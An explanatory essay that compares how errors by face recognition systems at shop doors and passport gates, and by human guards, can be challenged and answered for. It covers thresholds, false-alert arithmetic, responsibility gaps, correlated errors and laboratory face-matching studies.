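# Accountability and recourse when automated decision systems err, compared with human decision-makers

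## How a face recognition system at a door decides, and where it can go wrong

An automated decision system is software whose output settles, or largely settles, what happens to a person. Public agencies use these systems to pay or stop benefits, employers to record who has started a shift, and border agencies to open passport gates. Some shops use them to identify visitors whom staff should turn away. People made all these decisions before software did, and sometimes got them wrong. Comparing the errors of software and people means asking how the affected person can challenge a decision, who is accountable for it, and what it takes to undo the system or human practice that produced it.

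Face recognition at an entrance is a convenient example because the decision is simple, to let the visitor in or not, and has a familiar human equivalent in the guard at the door. Software and staff usually make the decision together.

### One visitor, from camera to approach

Some supermarkets keep a watchlist, the stored faces of people they want stopped or refused entry. At Foodstuffs South Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, specially trained staff compile the list. The group promises in its *Facial Recognition Factsheet* that they add only people involved in serious retail crime.

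*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes three parts of the software that processes a visitor's picture from the camera at a door. A detector finds the face, crops it and shrinks it, often to only 112 by 112 pixels. A feature extractor then turns the cropped picture into a template, which is a list of numbers describing the face. Developers train the extractor, a neural network, on a very large number of labelled photographs so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates even when the light, the expression or the person's age has changed. Finally, a comparator computes a similarity score for two templates. It generally treats each template as a point in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance between the two points. The shorter the distance, the higher the score.

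The system commonly compares the visitor's template with every template on the watchlist. The shop has chosen a threshold, the score needed for the software to report a match. If a score reaches the threshold, the system alerts staff that the visitor appears to match an entry. If no score does, the system sends no alert. In a 2024 trial by Foodstuffs North Island, a separate co-operative, the system deleted 99.999% of scanned faces within a minute, according to the *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* by New Zealand's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner.

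The National Academies warn that a similarity score is neither a probability nor a "percentage match". Foodstuffs North Island told the public that its system raised an alert on a match "with at least 90% accuracy", which is easy to misread as meaning that nine alerts in ten would be right. Each developer uses its own scale, some running from 0 to 1, others from 0.6 to 0.9 or from 0 to 19,000, and no standard defines what a given value means. Operators interpret the scores anyway, which can bias whoever checks the alert.

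In human review, a person checks the software's output before it takes effect, or afterwards in other systems. According to *Facial Recognition*, Foodstuffs South Island's public account of its system, two trained employees examine each alert, decide whether it is a match and choose a response. They may watch the visitor, call the police or ask the visitor to leave. Someone then has to find and approach the right person, who may already be among the shelves.

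### Identification and verification

The shop's search is identification, a one-to-many search for a person among stored faces. A passport gate performs verification, a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be. The gate's software compares the traveller's live picture only with the passport photograph. Both tasks use the same components and can produce two kinds of error: a false match, in which the software treats two different people as the same person, and a false non-match, in which it fails to match two pictures of the same person.

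The harm a face recognition error causes depends on where the system is used. Nearly everyone at a passport gate is the rightful holder of the passport, so the typical harm is a false non-match that locks out the right person. That traveller can try again or go to an officer who compares face and document by eye. A worker signing in through an app may have no such alternative, and the National Academies point out that repeated false non-matches can then look like a failure to come to work. A false match at a gate or in an app mostly helps an impostor. At a shop door where the system checks for banned customers, a false match instead brings a guard to an innocent customer, while a false non-match lets a banned customer in unnoticed.

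How an error affects the person at the door depends on whether the system holds a list of people to admit or people to keep out, and not only on how many comparisons it makes. The National Academies' *Use Cases* describes office turnstiles that compare a visitor's face with those of all current employees and invited guests. This is also identification, but because the list is of people to admit, the person sent to the security desk is the one the software fails to recognise.

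### Three sources of error

A shop can stop the wrong person because its software has matched the wrong face. Most people who enter a shop are not on any watchlist, and according to the National Academies, searches for people who are not in the database are the primary source of false matches. Family resemblance is a particular problem. When testers placed a photograph of a woman among 12 million others and searched with a photograph of her sister, every algorithm returned the woman as the closest match. A strict similarity threshold can rule out a sister, but it will hardly ever rule out an identical twin.

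The risk of a false match is also much higher for some groups than for others. In the US government's tests of March 2025, the top-performing system falsely matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, compared with once in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, which reports these figures, cautions that ratios between such narrow groups are noisy. It also cites the chief scientist of a leading supplier, who says the difference between racial groups in practice is only a factor of about 1.5.

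The software may also correctly match someone to a watchlist entry that is itself wrong, because staff enrolled the wrong person, or the right person for something they did not do. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog essay, recounts the case of Byron Long, whom a B&M store in Cardiff turned away after he was wrongly accused of stealing £75 worth of goods three weeks before. CCTV footage showed that on that earlier visit he had bought a single packet of cat treats and paid for it. More accurate software would not prevent this kind of mistake, and would only identify the wrongly listed person more reliably.

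Finally, staff can act on the wrong person even when the software and the list are both correct. After employees at a London supermarket told Warren Rajah to leave, Sainsbury's said the system had raised an alert about someone else and the employees had approached the wrong man. Facewatch, the supplier, agreed. Both companies had an interest in clearing the technology, and a customer in the store has no way to check such an explanation.

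The Office of the Privacy Commissioner works through an example in which a customer is asked to leave a shop and wants it to delete their details. The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the shop enrolled the wrong person, it must remove the entry. If the software made a false match, the customer has no entry to remove. The shop can instead attach a warning to the entry they were matched to, make a new template from a better photograph, review its match threshold, or delete that entry if the stored picture is too poor. If staff approached the wrong person, the shop needs to change how they respond to alerts. In every case the customer sees only a guard asking them to leave, so they cannot tell which remedy to ask for.

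A guard without any software can make all three kinds of mistake. The guard may mistake a stranger for someone on a sheet of printed photographs. Matching unfamiliar faces is hard even for trained examiners, and people do it worse when they are hurried, short of sleep or looking at someone of another race. The sheet may include someone the manager barred unjustly. Or the guard may recognise a banned customer correctly but send a colleague who stops the wrong person. If the guard works from memory, the visitor also has no picture to dispute.

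### How many alerts are false

A very small error rate can still produce a steady supply of wrong alerts. The following figures are illustrative. A shop receives 10,000 visits a day and keeps 500 people on its watchlist, and the software makes one false match in every million comparisons. The expected number of false alerts is the product of the three:

10,000 visits × 500 entries × 1/1,000,000 = 5 false alerts a day.

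Suppose that on the same day the system also raises 10 true alerts, for people who are on the list. Staff then receive 15 alerts, of which 5, or one in three, are wrong. If only one listed person had come in, five of the six alerts would have been wrong with the same software. The share of wrong alerts therefore depends on how many listed people turn up as well as on the quality of the algorithm. One in three is a realistic figure. In the Foodstuffs North Island trial, staff confirmed 1,208 of 1,742 alerts, though an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false.

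False alerts occur on average in 500 of every million visits by innocent people, or one visit in 2,000. If these errors fell at random, someone who shops once a week would wait about 38 years for one. They do not fall at random, because a customer who resembles someone on the list will probably resemble them next week too, and in any other shop that uses the same software and the same entry. Errors that fall repeatedly on the same people because the decisions share software, data or a list are called correlated errors. Five false alerts a day may therefore involve five new people each day or the same few regulars every time.

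Unequal error rates further concentrate the burden of false alerts. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 visits come from people whose false match rate is ten times everyone else's. Those visits produce 5 false alerts and the other 9,000 produce 4.5, so the group making a tenth of the visits receives more than half of the false alerts.

Staff may catch a false alert before it leads to a wrongful ejection. How often they do has to be measured, but the check is likely to be hard because the faces the software confuses often look alike. The Federation of American Scientists warns that people may be unable to correct such errors.

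### What the threshold trades

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the list. In the invented example, 12 listed people visit that day.

| Threshold | False matches per comparison | False alerts a day | Listed visitors recognised | Listed visitors missed | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 11 | 1 | 82% |
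| Middle | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 33% |
| High | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 7% |

No row is correct in itself. A shop that fears violent offenders may accept the low threshold even though it flags 50 innocent customers, who had no say in the choice. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) sets the threshold, often on the supplier's recommendation.

This division of labour has already caused a public dispute. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the test had used the default threshold of 80%, and that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as policing. The ACLU answered that a default that produces such results is itself dangerous without clear guidance. Both sides had a point,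 and a person wrongly matched at 80% could have blamed either Amazon or the organisation using the software, with no obvious way to choose between them.

Better pictures can reduce both kinds of error, which changing the threshold cannot do. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million, the best system tested in March 2026 missed about one true match in 500 when comparing two mugshots. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this with a search of visa photographs using pictures taken at a kiosk, where the miss rate rose to about one in 30. A ceiling camera in a shop is likely to do worse, because it films people who are not looking at it.

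### Challenge, responsibility and undoing

Recourse is any means of getting a wrong decision put right, including review, appeal, complaint and lawsuit. Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it changed. A shop that publishes a complaints address offers recourse, but very little contestability if the customer cannot see the alert, the stored picture or the reason for the entry. A shopper mistaken for a thief has to prove they are not on a list they have never seen, while a traveller refused by a passport gate already has the passport as evidence. According to SmarterArticles, Rajah ended up sending Facewatch a passport and a headshot to establish that he was not on the list.

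New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner considers whether workers can challenge errors when judging if a workplace system is acceptable. It advises that a single false rejection at a restricted site does not necessarily break the accuracy rule, provided the worker can challenge it, the fault is not systemic and the company regularly reviews its errors.

Algorithmic recourse is a narrower, technical idea. It means telling a person what to change about themselves to get a different outcome. A lender's software might show a refused applicant how much more income they would have needed to get the loan. At a gate, the advice can be as simple as taking off a cap or facing the camera, and some image-checking software gives it automatically. Such advice is nearly useless to the shopper whose face resembles a shoplifter's, because they would have to change their face.

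Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. A guard who acts alone answers to an employer, who can at least ask what the guard saw. With face recognition, the explanation may be split among the employee who approached the person, the shop that chose the threshold, and the supplier that built the software. A competing shop may also hold part of it, because the National Academies describe watchlists that rival local stores compile jointly. Each of these parties may know only its own part of what happened.

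A shop can reverse a single decision, which lets one person back in and leaves the system as it was, or it can withdraw the system. Withdrawal means switching the system off and repairing the decisions it has already made, and the repair may be the harder part. A shop that has turned away customers after false matches often has no names or addresses for them, because they were never on its list. Similarly, an employer can retrain or dismiss a guard, but the bans the guard imposed stay in force until somebody reviews them.

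## Arguments that machine errors are harder to challenge and to answer for, and the replies

Guards at shop doors also make mistakes, so critics of face recognition need to show that its errors are worse in some way than a guard's. They have offered three main reasons: people can question a guard but not a match score, nobody is properly responsible for what software does, and the software wrongly flags the same people at one shop after another.

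### Whether a score is harder to challenge than a guard's reasons

The argument about challenge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To get a wrong decision changed, the affected person has to show what is wrong with the grounds for it.
2. A human decision-maker can state those grounds and answer questions about them, whereas software returns only a score.
3. A wrong decision by software is therefore harder to get changed.

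Computer scientists have mostly responded by attaching explanations to the score. Counterfactual explanations, a common kind, describe what would have changed the result, as when a lender names the income that would have secured the loan. Two papers from 2026 argue that such explanations suit algorithmic recourse much better than they suit contestability. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that recourse concerns the next application, which the borrower may win by earning more, while contesting a refusal means asking the bank to revoke a decision it has already made. Recourse also presumes cooperation, because the borrower accepts the refusal as correct and the bank loses little by giving advice. A borrower who contests the refusal is an adversary, and the bank may prefer that the error stay hidden.

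Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the distinction exact. Their examples are loans and accusations of cheating, but the definitions carry over to a shop. Let y equal 1 if a visitor really is the person on the watchlist, and 0 if not. With perfect knowledge the shop would stop the visitor exactly when y = 1. It has only measured features x, such as a picture from the camera, so the best available rule is to stop the visitor when

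P(y = 1 | x) > τ,

where τ is the level of certainty the shop has chosen to require. The shop does not know this probability either. It has a model's estimate, computed from features that somebody may have recorded wrongly, and in face recognition a similarity score stands in for the estimate.

A decision can therefore err by being wrong about y or by differing from what the correct features warrant. Stopping an innocent visitor who looks exactly like a listed thief may be the first kind of error but not the second, because the visitor's image does match the thief.

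Counterfactual explanations seldom establish either kind of error. Suppose a bank tells a rejected borrower that ten dollars more in monthly income would have changed the result. The borrower may fairly object that two such similar people deserve the same answer. Even then, the mistake could be lending to the slightly richer person. The explanation shows only that the model is wrong about the borrower or someone similar, and since most models make some errors, the bank can admit this and still refuse the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods, one that estimates whether each feature raises or lowers the score and one that finds a set of features sufficient for the result.

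They identify three kinds of evidence that work better. The borrower can show that the bank recorded something wrongly and that the correct value would change the outcome, or present a fact that the software never considered. The CCTV footage of Byron Long paying for his cat treats was evidence of the second kind, as is a passport shown by a shopper mistaken for someone else.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. If seven of ten such models flag a visitor and three do not, then at least three are wrong, whichever answer is correct. A model picked at random from the ten therefore errs about this visitor with a probability of at least 30%. In general,

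P(error) ≥ min(share of models that flag the visitor, share that do not).

The bound does not reveal which side is mistaken, so it is a better reason for a second look than for a reversal.

The passport example undermines the argument's first premise, because the holder doesn't need to know why the software reported a match, only to find somebody with the authority to look at the passport and overrule the alert. A guard can do that on the spot. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) points out that software often can't, because it accepts only the information its designers provided for. It describes a system for allocating home care that asked whether a person had any foot problems. An assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. A shop that has employees check each alert keeps some of the guard's flexibility, provided that they may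 listen to the customer as well as compare the pictures.

When a decision rests on a wrong record, an even simpler remedy is to show the person the record. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its figure for her debts is out of date. Showing Aisha her file would always expose the mistake, while a counterfactual explanation would do so only if it happened to mention debt. This remedy is harder to apply when a shop uses facial recognition, because after a false match the stored picture shows someone else, whose privacy the shop must also consider.

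### Five ways for a challenge to fail

Good evidence is little use to someone who has nowhere to submit it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes five points at which a challenge can fail. The shop-door examples are invented.

1. Opacity. A guard asks a customer to leave and gives no reason.
2. Explanation without evidence. The manager says that the system matched the customer to someone on the watchlist, but will not disclose the score, the picture or the date of the entry.
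3. Evidence without a forum. The customer obtains the two pictures, which plainly show different people. The shop refers the complaint to the supplier, and the supplier refers it back to the shop.
4. A forum without standards. The shop has a complaints office, but no rule says how closely two faces must match or what proof of theft an entry needs. The office can decide as it likes.
5. Standards without remedies. The office finds that the shop made a mistake and apologises. Nobody changes the entry, and the following week the guard stops the same customer.

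A human manager who bans people on a hunch and refuses to discuss it can produce all five of these failures. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 of the submissions on Australia's draft ethics framework for AI and found that many submitters expected the same processes for challenging an algorithm's decision as for challenging a person's.

Stewart thinks software differs at the second point, because a lawyer can cross-examine a guard but not a program. But a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 can be tested exactly, which is rarely possible with human judgement. Stewart would therefore give people a right to submit altered inputs, perhaps 50 of them, and see whether the result changed. A wrongly stopped shopper might submit several photographs and learn how each one scored against the entry. A real shoplifter could use the same service to learn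 how to avoid a match, for example by wearing a particular hat. For fraud detection, which raises a similar worry, Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests.

Stewart argues that access to evidence matters more than explanation, based on a collection of 168 legal cases about automated decisions, of which 120 had ended. In those 120 cases, claimants who obtained at least partial evidence of how the system behaved won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Four of the unsuccessful claimants without evidence had received detailed explanations.

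These figures are weak evidence, and Stewart claims only that they show where challenges fail. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, and some claimants may obtain evidence because their cases are already strong. One person coded all the cases, and the totals differ slightly between tables. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable allegation about the system, which is close to counting them as having a good case.

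Some of the coding also looks wrong. Stewart lists *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a claim that social media companies had aided terrorists, as failing because American law shields websites from liability for what users post, despite full scrutiny of the algorithm. But the US Supreme Court rejected the claim on different grounds, before the parties had exchanged any evidence.

### The double-standard reply

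The second premise is that human decision-makers can say why they decided as they did. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) doubt this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, and accuse critics of software of a double standard. People act on hunches and first impressions and then make up reasons, often without noticing. Judges have to give reasons, but they have wide discretion, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. We accept a short statement of the factors that mattered to the judge, rather than an account of what went on in the judge's brain. Software can supply a similar statement by estimating how much each factor counted.

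Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think the double standard exists because people wrongly believe they understand human decision-makers and so ask less of them. For example, the guard at the door can give the reason "You looked like the man in the photograph," but that is no more help to the customer in challenging the decision than a high similarity score.

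Barocas and colleagues accept that individual minds are opaque, but reply that Zerilli and colleagues have chosen the wrong comparison. Many automated decision systems replace organisations, such as a benefits office or a lender's credit department. These organisations keep files, give written reasons and hear appeals because individual employees are unreliable. Automation can remove those protections, and the fact that a lone clerk would have been just as inscrutable does not justify removing them.

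How well this answers the double-standard argument depends on what the software replaced. It is a strong answer in a benefits office but a weaker one at many shop doors, where the guard's decision was final and nobody recorded it, so there were few protections to lose. A system that records each alert and requires two employees to agree may even add protections.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that software may be as transparent as people but argues that it is opaque in a less familiar way. Human thinking evolved slowly and works much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what mistakes to expect from it. AI systems differ widely from one another and change quickly. This point applies in shops, where a manager can guess when a tired guard is likely to make a mistake but not whom the software will misidentify after the supplier installs a new version.

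Testing can restore some of this lost knowledge. A laboratory can run an algorithm on millions of pairs of faces, which would be impractical with a guard. The need for such tests is a reason to demand more of software than of a guard, at least until someone has done them. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in particular kinds of situation.

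### Records, tests and audits

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software may in some respects be easier to inspect than a person. An employer who rejects a woman can deny that her sex had anything to do with it, and may believe the denial. Investigators cannot repeat the interview with a man in her place, but they can rerun a hiring algorithm with one detail of the application changed, examine its training data, and check what its developers designed it to predict. The argument holds only if the organisation keeps the necessary records and lets outsiders examine them, as Kleinberg and colleagues stress.

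Entrance systems can fail that condition, sometimes for good reasons. Deleting scanned faces promptly, as in the Foodstuffs North Island trial, protects the privacy of everyone scanned. But it can also remove the image that a wrongly stopped shopper might have used to show that the software never matched them. Without that record, an investigator has to rely on staff members' memories, as they would if no software had been used.

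Some writers doubt that individual challenges are the right remedy, and Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues for regular audits instead. Research dating back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 suggests that adding human review to statistical predictions tends to produce more errors. Wealthier and better-informed people are also more likely to appeal, so an appeal system may correct the errors that affect them and leave other people's in place. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, shares the worry that human reviewers bring their own biases, but concludes that designers should provide for challenges at every stage of a system's life.

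Meehl's finding concerns predictions, such as whether a patient will recover, whereas a shopper who shows a passport is offering direct evidence of who they are. A person who reads it has a good chance of correcting the error. Audits do little for this shopper because, as Stewart observes, someone cannot use a finding about a system's average bias to show that it misjudged them. The point about unequal access to appeals is harder to answer, and it applies equally to complaints about guards.

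### Whether anyone answers for the error

*Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* distinguishes three kinds of responsibility for a mistake: causal (who caused it), moral (who deserves blame for it) and role (whose job it was to prevent it). When a guard stops the wrong customer after a false alert, the software is one of the causes, and preventing the mistake may have been the store manager's job, but it can still be unclear whether anyone deserves blame.

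In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the errors of machines that learn. He starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can predict and control. Ordinary products meet this condition. If someone burns down the house while using a candle properly, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nothing in the normal use of candles prepares the user for an explosion. But a machine that keeps learning after its sale changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

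Face recognition at a shop door fits this argument poorly. Developers usually train the network before the shop switches it on, and it doesn't change until the supplier issues a new version. Nobody can predict which customer it will mistake for a thief, but the shop can estimate before opening how many false alerts to expect each day. People who knowingly impose a risk on strangers can be responsible for the harm without knowing in advance who will suffer it, as a speeding driver is for hitting a pedestrian.

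Machine errors can also be hard to answer for because many people contribute to them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, in a discussion of public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. A single false alert may involve an engineer who selected training photographs, a supplier who recommended a threshold, a manager who accepted the recommendation, an employee who uploaded a blurred picture, two colleagues who confirmed the match and the guard who approached the customer. Each can truthfully say that the mistake would not have happened without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

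Even so, somebody often gets the blame, and it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the worker nearest to an automated system may similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

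A guard who responds to alerts is badly exposed to blame for the system's errors. Other people have made most of the judgement, the guard has a few seconds to act on it, and the customer meets nobody else. Sainsbury's said that in the Warren Rajah incident the system was right and the employees approached the wrong man. One would expect that account whether the employees really had made the mistake or were serving as a crumple zone. An outsider needs the record of the alert to tell which, so a worker who wants to escape unfair blame depends on the same evidence as the customer. Experiments can test whether observers actually blame the nearest worker.

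The usual reply to worries about responsibility is that people in an organisation chose to buy the software, set its threshold, decided whom to list and told the guard to act on alerts. The law can also hold an organisation accountable without finding it at fault. Many countries make employers pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, and legislators could treat the deployer of a face recognition system in the same way. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) likewise discusses responsibility for learning robots as something that policies have to assign, taking into account how hard such robots are to predict. Matthias has also turned to the organisations behind the machines, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

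Defenders of software add that large human bureaucracies also spread blame. A clerk who wrongly refuses a benefit may have followed a manual that a committee wrote on a minister's instructions. Barocas and colleagues, drawing on Nissenbaum, answer that software makes matters worse because nobody seems to have made the decision, and people find it easier to dispute a decision when they can identify who made it. Software from an outside supplier can also be harder to question than a department's manual, because a minister can order the department to explain the manual, while a shop may have no right to learn how its supplier's network works.

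Making the deployer pay would close only part of the gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides Matthias's problem into gaps in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the readiness to prevent harm). A shop that compensates a customer has made up for the lack of anyone to blame, but it may still be unable to tell the customer what happened.

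### Whether repeated errors are worse

The remaining argument would hold even if customers could challenge the software's decisions and the shop were fully accountable for them. Its best-known version comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman. They concede that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right that employers pursue their own interests sensibly, and they can apply elsewhere. Barocas and colleagues disagree, and think that anyone who makes highly consequential decisions owes the people affected a good reason.

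When every employer uses the same screening software, an applicant it misjudges can't get around the error by applying elsewhere and loses access to a whole area of life. Creel and Hellman argue that such exclusion needs a justification. Serving the employers' interests is one, though perhaps not a strong enough one, and an arbitrary rule lacks even that. This objection holds even if the software passes the usual statistical tests of fairness, because those tests compare groups and can miss an individual whom the same rule rejects everywhere.

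Some arithmetic shows how much sharing matters. Suppose that five shops each have a guard, and that each guard wrongly refuses 1% of innocent visitors independently of the others. All five refuse a given visitor with probability

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Now suppose that the five doors share one system whose errors always fall on the same people. Anyone whom it refuses at one door it refuses at all of them, so the probability is 0.01, or one in a hundred. The expected number of wrong refusals per visitor is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 in both cases. For a million innocent people who each visit all five shops, the expected totals are as follows.

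| | Five independent guards | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People refused at least once | 49,010 | 10,000 |
| People refused at exactly one door | 48,030 | 0 |
| People refused at all five doors | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

A test of average accuracy would give the two arrangements the same mark.

Real doors lie somewhere between the two columns. Guards may share a prejudice, for example, which can lead them to refuse the same people even without any software. Suppose that each guard has an even chance of refusing anyone from a particular 1% of the population, and refuses other people just often enough to keep the overall refusal rate at 1%. The probability that all five refuse a randomly chosen person is then about 0.01 × 0.5⁵, or one in 3,200, which is roughly three million times the probability for independent guards.

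Shared software does not make exactly the same errors each time, because lighting and camera angle vary. If the shops keep separate lists, a customer's lookalike may appear on only one of them. Buying from different suppliers protects customers less reliably, because software trained on similar photographs may make similar mistakes. In the test the National Academies describe, every algorithm picked out the same woman's sister. Human review may not prevent repeated errors either, since the same resemblance could mislead staff at all five shops.

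The table also suggests an objection to Creel and Hellman, because the independent guards wrongly refuse almost five times as many people. If every refusal did the same harm, the two columns would be equally bad. Repetition is worse only if the fifth refusal harms a person more than the first. It plainly does with food shops, since a customer can go to another shop after one refusal but has nowhere to go after five. The case is weaker for nightclubs. Creel and Hellman accept this, and say the seriousness of the wrong depends on how complete the exclusion is and how much the thing being denied matters.

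Zerilli and colleagues reject the idea that software's reach justifies stricter transparency rules for it. They note that a supreme court also binds millions of people, and that high stakes call for close scrutiny whoever decides. They may be right about transparency, but their argument does not address the complaint about exclusion. The same complaint would apply to a paper list of banned customers that every guard in town had to enforce. With a shared system, one correction might at least open all five doors, if it reached every copy of the list.

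As a remedy, Creel and Hellman propose keeping several equally accurate models and choosing one at random for each decision. These models can make mistakes about different people, so a customer whom one model mistakes for a thief could get in on a visit when another was used. Fewer people would be shut out everywhere and more would be stopped once, which is closer to the left-hand column of the table. This would not help a customer like Byron Long, who was falsely accused, because every accurate model would recognise him.

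## Laboratory tests of face matching by people, by software and by both together

The strength of the arguments about guards and software depends partly on how often each mistakes one face for another and whether a person checking the software would notice its mistakes. Psychologists have measured both, mostly by showing people two faces and asking whether they belong to the same person.

### People without software

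In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 passport officers, whose job includes comparing faces, at their desks in Sydney. Students posing as applicants went from desk to desk and gave each officer a numbered card. When the officer typed in the number, a laptop showed a photograph of either the student or a lookalike for ten seconds. The students did not know which photograph was shown. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

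Checking real passports is harder in some respects. The photographs in the experiment were a few days old, whereas a passport photograph may be years old. The researchers also had to find each lookalike in a group of only 17 students, while a fraudster can search more widely.

Practice did not seem to make the officers more accurate. Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs without a time limit. The two groups were about equally accurate, although the officers took much longer. Overall, they recognised 71% of the true pairs and 89% of the pairs that showed different people. On a standard face-matching test the officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% for the general population. Length of service did not predict accuracy on any of the tests. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would score 50%. White and colleagues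 suggest that officers do not learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right, and that passport offices should select staff by testing them.

Wirth and Carbon, however, found that German passport officers did better than novices, though those with longer service did worse (reported in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*). Nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. A supermarket's assurance that trained staff check every alert is therefore worth little unless the shop has measured how well they do it.

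The 14% is the error rate for people whom the researchers had paired with a lookalike. Most visitors do not closely resemble anyone on a guard's sheet of photographs, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of innocent visitors a guard would stop.

Some specialists do much better than passport officers. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues tested three kinds: examiners who write reports for courts, reviewers who make quicker decisions on matters such as visa applications, and "super-recognisers" with a natural gift for faces (University of New South Wales, *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, 2018). All three groups beat fingerprint examiners and students, though individual scores varied widely. The researchers also ran four algorithms built between 2015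 and 2017 on the same test, and the newest scored above the median forensic examiner.

Specialists also differ in how they express doubt. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used all of a seven-point certainty scale, while super-recognisers mostly chose the confident ends. A customer disputing a match would do better with a reviewer willing to record doubt.

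Even specialists make many mistakes when software has chosen the faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven super-recognisers scored 97% on a test with pairs of pictures, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. On a test that imitated checking a list of possible matches from face recognition software, they scored 76%, 69% and 46%. A list offers more ways to go wrong than a single pair, which may explain part of the drop. But the software also fills the list with the faces it rates most similar, and it uses the same method to select the alerts that shop staff see.

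### Software without people

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses large collections of official photographs to test algorithms that developers submit. According to the supplier Neurotechnology, NIST's one-to-one tests in October 2026 covered six scenarios, with images that included mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border crossings and kiosks.

Even algorithms well below the top of the rankings make few errors. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports March 2026 results for an algorithm that ranked 112th of more than 350. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million comparisons, it failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs that showed the same person.

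That result isn't directly comparable with the Sydney officers' 14%, because the officers saw different pictures and their mismatched pairs were chosen to look alike. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) offers a better comparison. A research algorithm classified every pair correctly in two difficult tests. When 129 members of the public saw almost the same pairs for two to ten seconds each, they were right 65% of the time. So on reasonably good photographs, current software is much more accurate than a typical person.

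Searching a watchlist is harder than comparing two pictures, because the software has to give a low score to every wrong entry. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match. In the invented shop, the rate is 0.05%, or one false match per 2,000 visits by people not on the watchlist.

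In July 2024 one of the best algorithms, from NEC, missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). A competitor, IDEMIA Public Security, came first in most one-to-many scenarios in August 2024. IDEMIA (2026) has since reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry made in searches with visa and border photographs.

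These averages hide large differences between groups, because a system normally applies one threshold to everybody. NIST cites an algorithm whose false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as European women, so each search for an East Asian woman had more chances of a false match. If false matches occur mainly within a group, the difference in group size explains a factor of about three, and the algorithm explains the remaining factor of about 60. West African women were the smallest group in the database, yet their rate was about 19 times that of European women.

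### People who have seen the software's answer

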